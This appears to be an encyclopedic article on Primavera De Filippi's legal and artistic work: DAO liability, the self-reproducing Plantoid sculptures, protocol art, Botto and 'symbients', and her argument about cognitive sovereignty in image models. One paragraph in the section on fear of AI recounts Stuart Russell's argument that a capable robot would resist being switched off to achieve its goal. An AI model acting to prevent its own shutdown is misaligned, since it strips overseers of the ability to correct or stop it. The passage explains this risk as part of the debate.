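Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who writes on AI ethics, objects to legal personality for AI systems because the people responsible for them could use it to escape liability. If a firm's trading program were legally responsible for its own debts, the firm could keep the profits and leave injured customers to sue a program with no money.

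Her objection only partly applies to DAOs. Limited liability already protects the shareholders of ordinary companies, and under the model law a DAO's members can still lose what they put in. Those who vote to defy a court can lose more. But companies usually have named directors with legal duties, while a DAO might have no one who is named or has such duties. If its only member were another DAO, an injured person could have almost as much trouble finding someone to hold responsible as Bryson fears with AI. A legislature could reduce this risk by requiring every DAO to have a named human representative and a minimum reserve, but some of the people involved would then lose their pseudonymity.

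## Her art and her views on artificial intelligence

De Filippi began work on the Plantoid in 2014 because people had trouble taking her legal questions seriously. Ethereum was not yet running, and she told Meier that listeners reacted as if she were describing a science-fiction film. So she set out to build a DAO that they could walk up to and pay.

### How a Plantoid reproduces

The name plays on "android", because a Plantoid imitates a plant as an android imitates a person. Its body is a flower of welded metal with electronics inside. Its "spirit", as De Filippi calls it, is a smart contract that collects money and runs the procedure for commissioning the next sculpture. An early description, *plantoid*, by the Austrian arts centre STWST, credits three collaborators: David Bovill, who had created a currency for art; the electronics artist Vincent Roudaut; and the metalworker Sara Renaud.

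The first Plantoid appeared in 2015 at Ars Electronica, a festival of art and technology in Austria, and took payment in bitcoin. According to CoinDesk's *This Robot Plant Needs You and Bitcoin to Reproduce*, its leaves opened one by one as the balance grew, and a display of colour and light signalled that it had enough bitcoin to reproduce.

In later versions, anyone who pays also receives a digital "seed" in the form of an NFT (non-fungible token), a unique blockchain entry that records who holds a digital item. People tell Plantoid 15 what future they are dreaming of, and generative AI turns their answer into a video. Sotheby's estimated the price of one such seed at $7,000–10,000 in a March 2024 auction listing, *'Bespoke Seedling of an Imagined Future' from Plantoid 15*.

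Suppose a Plantoid needs $1,000 to reproduce, a figure the project once gave as an example. The other numbers are invented. Twenty visitors each pay $40 and receive a seed, so the smart contract holds $800. Some sell their seeds for a total of $2,000, and a 10% royalty brings in the remaining $200. The smart contract then opens a call for proposals. Three sculptors submit designs, which must meet requirements for things like form, size and materials, as Bitcoin Magazine explains. The seed holders vote, a sculptor named Clara wins, and the smart contract sends her the $1,000. She welds a new Plantoid, which starts collecting money for its own successor.

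The royalty is less automatic than the rest. Sotheby's listed its seed under ERC-721, a common technical standard for NFTs that does not itself make buyers pay royalties, so payment of the $200 can depend on the marketplace where people trade the seeds.

The voting rules have also changed. In 2017 De Filippi told Etienne Verbist of *ArtDependence* that each vote would count in proportion to the money the voter had given. By 2026 she described a vote among seed holders. If each seed carries one vote, a collector who buys eleven of the twenty can single-handedly choose the sculptor. De Filippi criticizes token voting in other DAOs for this same problem.

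### Authors, contracts and ownership

No one is clearly the author of a seed. A Plantoid cannot be the author, because copyright law requires a person. The visitor who paid made few artistic decisions, though someone who answers Plantoid 15's question does supply the theme. De Filippi built the machine but did not make the video, and she thinks her own claim is questionable. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case in which Thaler had named his machine as the creator of a picture, a US appeals court held that copyright requires a human author. A seed may have no human author, in which case it would have no copyright in the United States, and its holder could sell the token but could not stop anyone from copying the video.

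The commission raises an even harder legal question. If Clara keeps the $1,000 and welds nothing, somebody should be able to sue her, but it is unclear who. The Plantoid has no legal personality, so it cannot be a party to a contract. The seed holders chose her, but they may never have agreed to anything with her or with one another. De Filippi wrote the rules but promised Clara nothing. Under COALA's model law, a DAO that met the conditions could sue in its own name, which is a good practical argument for the proposal. Without such a law, an ordinary written contract between Clara and a named person would also solve the problem, but it would make the Plantoid less autonomous.

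STWST claims that Plantoids are not bought or sold and cannot be owned as objects. This is more convincing for the money a Plantoid holds than for the sculpture itself. A smart contract can hold coins that no one can withdraw, but the sculpture is a physical object in a gallery, and under ordinary property law it will usually have an owner. Commercial galleries also show the works. Gazelli's online page for Plantoid16 lists its material as "Scrap Metal on Blockchain" and its height as 60 centimetres, much as it would for any other sculpture.

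### The caretaker

In 2017 De Filippi described her dream project as an artwork that could reproduce "untethered from me or any other artist". She called the Plantoid completely autonomous, although she said it needed people to help it reproduce, as many plants need bees. Nine years later she told Meier that "autonomy is an aspiration" and that she was the Plantoid's "ultimate caretaker and maintainer". The smart contract stays on Ethereum, but the services that connect it to the sculpture keep closing or becoming obsolete, and sometimes the AI breaks.

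She also said that a Plantoid cannot die, since nobody has to feed it. That is true of the smart contract as long as Ethereum runs. But if she stopped making repairs and nobody replaced her, the metal flower would eventually stop responding when visitors paid it. Her admission fits her legal work well. The Plantoid's written rules cover payments and votes but don't mention the person who repairs it, on whom its survival depends.

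*Crypto art* (2019), a survey of art that uses blockchains, noted that few artists in the field had examined the values built into the technology and named the Plantoid as an exception. De Filippi took three Plantoids to the Burning Man festival in Nevada in 2018, and Gazelli Art House showed Plantoid14 in London in 2025. She has also exhibited at the Centre Pompidou and the Grand Palais in Paris. A newer series, Arborithms, is made up of digital trees with their own "DNA" that reproduce when people interact with them, according to Gazelli Art House's *Plantoid14*.

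### Protocol art

De Filippi now uses the Plantoid as her standard example of protocol art, in which the artist makes rules that another person or a machine carries out. She began drafting a manifesto for protocol art in 2019. The practice is much older than the name. The American artist Sol LeWitt, for example, wrote instructions for wall drawings that other people drew, and all authorised drawings made from them are equally genuine.

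She describes the result as "asynchronous co-authorship". De Filippi remains the author of the Plantoid protocol, while Clara is the author of the sculpture she welds, even if the two never meet. In *The Cerebral Samba*, Bauman (2026) quotes her as saying that an instance is "never a reproduction; it's a new production". The idea recalls her thesis, which treated a digital copy as a class with many instances. It works better as a description of how such art is made than as a statement of law. Copyright protects written instructions and program code, but not the method behind them, so a sculptor who built a similar money-collecting flower with her own code might owe De Filippi nothing.

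As other artists took up the term, De Filippi widened her definition to three categories. De Filippi and Bauman (2026), in *Living Aesthetics*, give examples of each:

- **Protocol as art:** the rules are the work, and others carry them out. Examples are LeWitt's wall drawings, the Plantoids and Holly+, a tool by Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst that lets other people make music with Herndon's voice.
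- **Art with protocols:** the artist uses rules, often someone else's, but keeps control of the final result. Vera Molnár, a pioneer of computer art, generated images by machine and then chose among them.
- **Art about protocols:** the work examines rules without running on them. Trevor Paglen's photographs of undersea internet cables are an example.

De Filippi considers the third category borderline and points out that writing about painting does not make someone a painter.

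The term reached a wider public through "Strange Rules", an exhibition at Palazzo Diedo in Venice from 4 May to 22 November 2026. Dryhurst, Herndon and Hans Ulrich Obrist curated it with Adriana Rispoli. De Filippi showed a Plantoid from 2017 and was on the programme for a public conversation in the opening week. The curators also invited scientists, including the biologist Michael Levin, reasoning that people who write such rules are artists too. According to the exhibition's announcement on e-flux, the protocol "is not the subject of the art: it is the art". This definition matches De Filippi's first category and, taken strictly, would exclude her third. The exhibition itself was broader, since it included Paglen.

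De Filippi and Bauman make the bolder claim that the Plantoid's parts together can be regarded as having a life. They compare its income to a metabolism and its commissions to reproduction. These comparisons help explain the machine but do not show that it is alive. Sculptors supply all the variation between Plantoids and voters do all the selecting, so the process is closer to plant breeding than to natural selection.

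Protocol art is also De Filippi's answer to artists who fear that AI will replace them. If a machine can make the pictures, she told Meier, the artist should "move up" and design the system that makes them. Her earlier text *Protocolism* similarly invited artists to turn their styles into protocols and treat machines as partners. This may be good advice for an established artist with a recognisable style, but it is less useful to the profession as a whole, because one protocol can produce thousands of works and the market may not need many people to write protocols.

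### Botto and the symbient

In 2021, the German artist Mario Klingemann launched Botto, an AI system that makes pictures guided by a DAO. A set of models generates images, and members vote on which to select. Their votes also influence what the models make next. By 2022, more than 5,000 people were taking part, and Botto was producing and selling work every week, according to *Botto* (Klingemann, Hudson and Epstein, 2022).

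De Filippi's essay "On Becoming Symbient" is about Botto. She argues that Botto relies on human judgment at first, but should gradually be able to make more aesthetic decisions itself as its software is trained on members' choices. She admits that members with more money have more votes, but says the team has set up programmes to give others a say. Simon Hudson, the human coordinator who leads Botto's DAO, told Meier in *Inside the BottoDAO* that a conversation with De Filippi had helped him understand his role.

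Botto and the Plantoid are examples of what she calls a symbient, an entity that arises from the interaction of living beings and synthetic systems and needs both. A small group of artists and researchers also uses the term. One of them, the software developer Jake Hartnell, summed up the idea for a talk in Berlin in June 2026 as "Not Clippy. Not Skynet. Not the Singularity." Clippy, Microsoft's cartoon office assistant, was only a tool, and the singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence surpasses human understanding. Hartnell's *Symbients* (2026) describes the future as "symbiosis, not replacement".

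The group's definitions of "symbient" are not entirely consistent. According to a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, symbients make and carry out their own decisions, but De Filippi says both Botto and the Plantoid are less autonomous than their creators would like. She also uses "symbient" for a kind of relationship between people and machines, and her views on AI depend mainly on this second meaning.

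### Does fear of AI depend on treating it as a tool?

De Filippi thinks two extreme positions dominate the debate about AI. One is that AI will destroy humanity, on purpose or by accident, and the other is that people will merge with machines and transcend their limits. In her view, both assume that one side must use the other, whether people control AI, AI controls people, or the two combine. She would rather ask how people want to live with machines, and compares this to choosing between exploiting nature and coexisting with it.

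She calls her approach "AInimist", after animism, the attribution of spirits to animals, plants and objects. It does not require believing that AI is conscious, just as a person can treat a stone as though it had a spirit without believing that it does, and find the world more beautiful as a result. This is a reasonable way to act while nobody can settle whether AI systems have experiences. But unlike a stone, an AI companion is sold by a company that profits from the user's attachment and can design the product to encourage it. Anyone who chooses a relationship with such a product is also dealing with its owner, and Bryson's worry about firms that hide behind their machines applies here too.

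Her account of the fear of AI is less convincing, because the best-known argument for that fear does not depend on regarding AI as a tool. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, illustrates the argument in *Human Compatible* (2019) with a robot told to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so if it is clever enough, it has a reason to prevent that. The same applies to almost any other goal. The robot would have this reason whether its owner thought of it as a servant, a friend or a spirit.

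Myers (2015) raised a version of this problem in *Plantoid*, an early review of De Filippi's own art, warning that DAOs could reduce people to badly paid workers serving "the incentives encoded into an inhuman system". Myers thought the Plantoid itself was benign, since its purpose is to pay people to make art. But if its smart contract automatically chose the lowest bid, even sculptors who felt warmly about the flowers would compete to work for less.

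De Filippi could reply that attitudes affect what people build. A team that wanted a partnership with machines might give users a vote, as her Plantoid does for its supporters, or limit what the software can do. That is plausible, but the votes and limits would then provide the protection. Her legal work, which examines who can change the code and who is accountable for it, is a better guide to designing them than the idea of the symbient. She also asks whether people want to "teach machines about exploitation too". AI models do learn from what people write, but that does not mean treating them kindly makes them safer.

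### Cognitive sovereignty

De Filippi's other main concern is that AI systems may limit what people can imagine. She calls the ability to think and create beyond those limits "cognitive sovereignty". Others use the term differently. For example, *The Memory Wars* (2025) applies it to AI assistants that remember their users, and to the power this could give companies and states.

Her argument is mostly about image generators. During training, such a model builds a latent space, a kind of map on which each point corresponds to an image the model could produce and similar images lie close together. When someone types "a pink elephant in the sky", a text encoder turns the words into numbers that steer the model towards a suitable region. De Filippi thinks prompts reach only a small part of the map, for two reasons.

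The first is preference tuning, in which developers adjust many models after the initial training to produce images that people have rated highly. This narrows the results towards a small range of polished styles. In *Off-Grid Aesthetics*, De Filippi argues that models producing bland "AI slop" are doing what their developers trained them to do, although people who complain about it often see it as a failure.

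The second reason is that users can prompt only for what words describe, so De Filippi argues that they cannot obtain an image of something nobody has named. Taken literally, this is too strong, because people can describe unfamiliar things by combining familiar words. Someone could ask for a teapot with a heron's legs without having a name for it. Users can also invent a word, which the text encoder will convert into numbers, although they cannot predict the picture. In her interview with Meier, De Filippi made the more defensible claim that reaching unnamed things is "very difficult".

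Artists used other methods before text prompts became common. In 2018 Klingemann exhibited a cabinet with a computer that produced an endless series of portraits, and he compared searching a latent space to travelling with a camera. For *Learning to See* (2017), Memo Akten trained models on narrow collections of images, then used them to render unrelated things. A model trained on pictures of the sea, for example, rendered fabric as waves.

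De Filippi wants to recover this kind of exploration with current models. One method is to skip the text encoder and pick points in the latent space directly. Another is to find a direction that corresponds to some quality, such as a person's age, and move an image gradually along it. A third is to start from a reference picture. She has written software that combines directions with reference pictures, and she looks for results just outside the familiar region, where shapes still resemble objects but have no name. Further out there is only noise. She says most of the results are "either ugly or dull". The ai-phi seminar announcement *Beyond the Promptable Latent Space* extends the idea to language models, whose tone and character researchers can also adjust without a prompt.

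Recent research supports her worry about sameness more than her explanation of it. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave many language models open-ended requests and found that their answers were strikingly similar. When asked for a metaphor about time, most compared it to a river. English has plenty of words for other metaphors, so a lack of names cannot be the reason, and training and preference tuning are more likely causes.

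An experiment by Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) comes closer to her claim about language. They had one model make a picture and another describe it, then used the description as the next prompt, and repeated the cycle many times. The pictures drifted towards about a dozen stock subjects, including lighthouses and Gothic cathedrals, even from very different starting points. Passing every image through words probably contributed to this, but the two models' biases may have too, and there was no person involved to reject repetitive pictures.

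The evidence about people is mixed. In experiments with 1,100 participants, Kumar and colleagues (2025) found that help from a language model could improve people's creative work while they had it, but might hinder them when they later worked alone. In another large experiment, Ashkinaze and colleagues (2025) asked people to think of new uses for everyday objects. Those who saw many AI-generated ideas were no more creative individually, but the group's ideas became more varied.

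De Filippi's remedy also depends on access to a model's latent space. The image captions in her essay name Stable Diffusion and FLUX-Schnell, models that anyone can download and modify. Commercial image generators on the web usually give users a text box and perhaps a way to upload a picture, while the latent space stays on the company's servers. For most people, then, cognitive sovereignty in her sense would require companies to release their models or offer more ways to control them.
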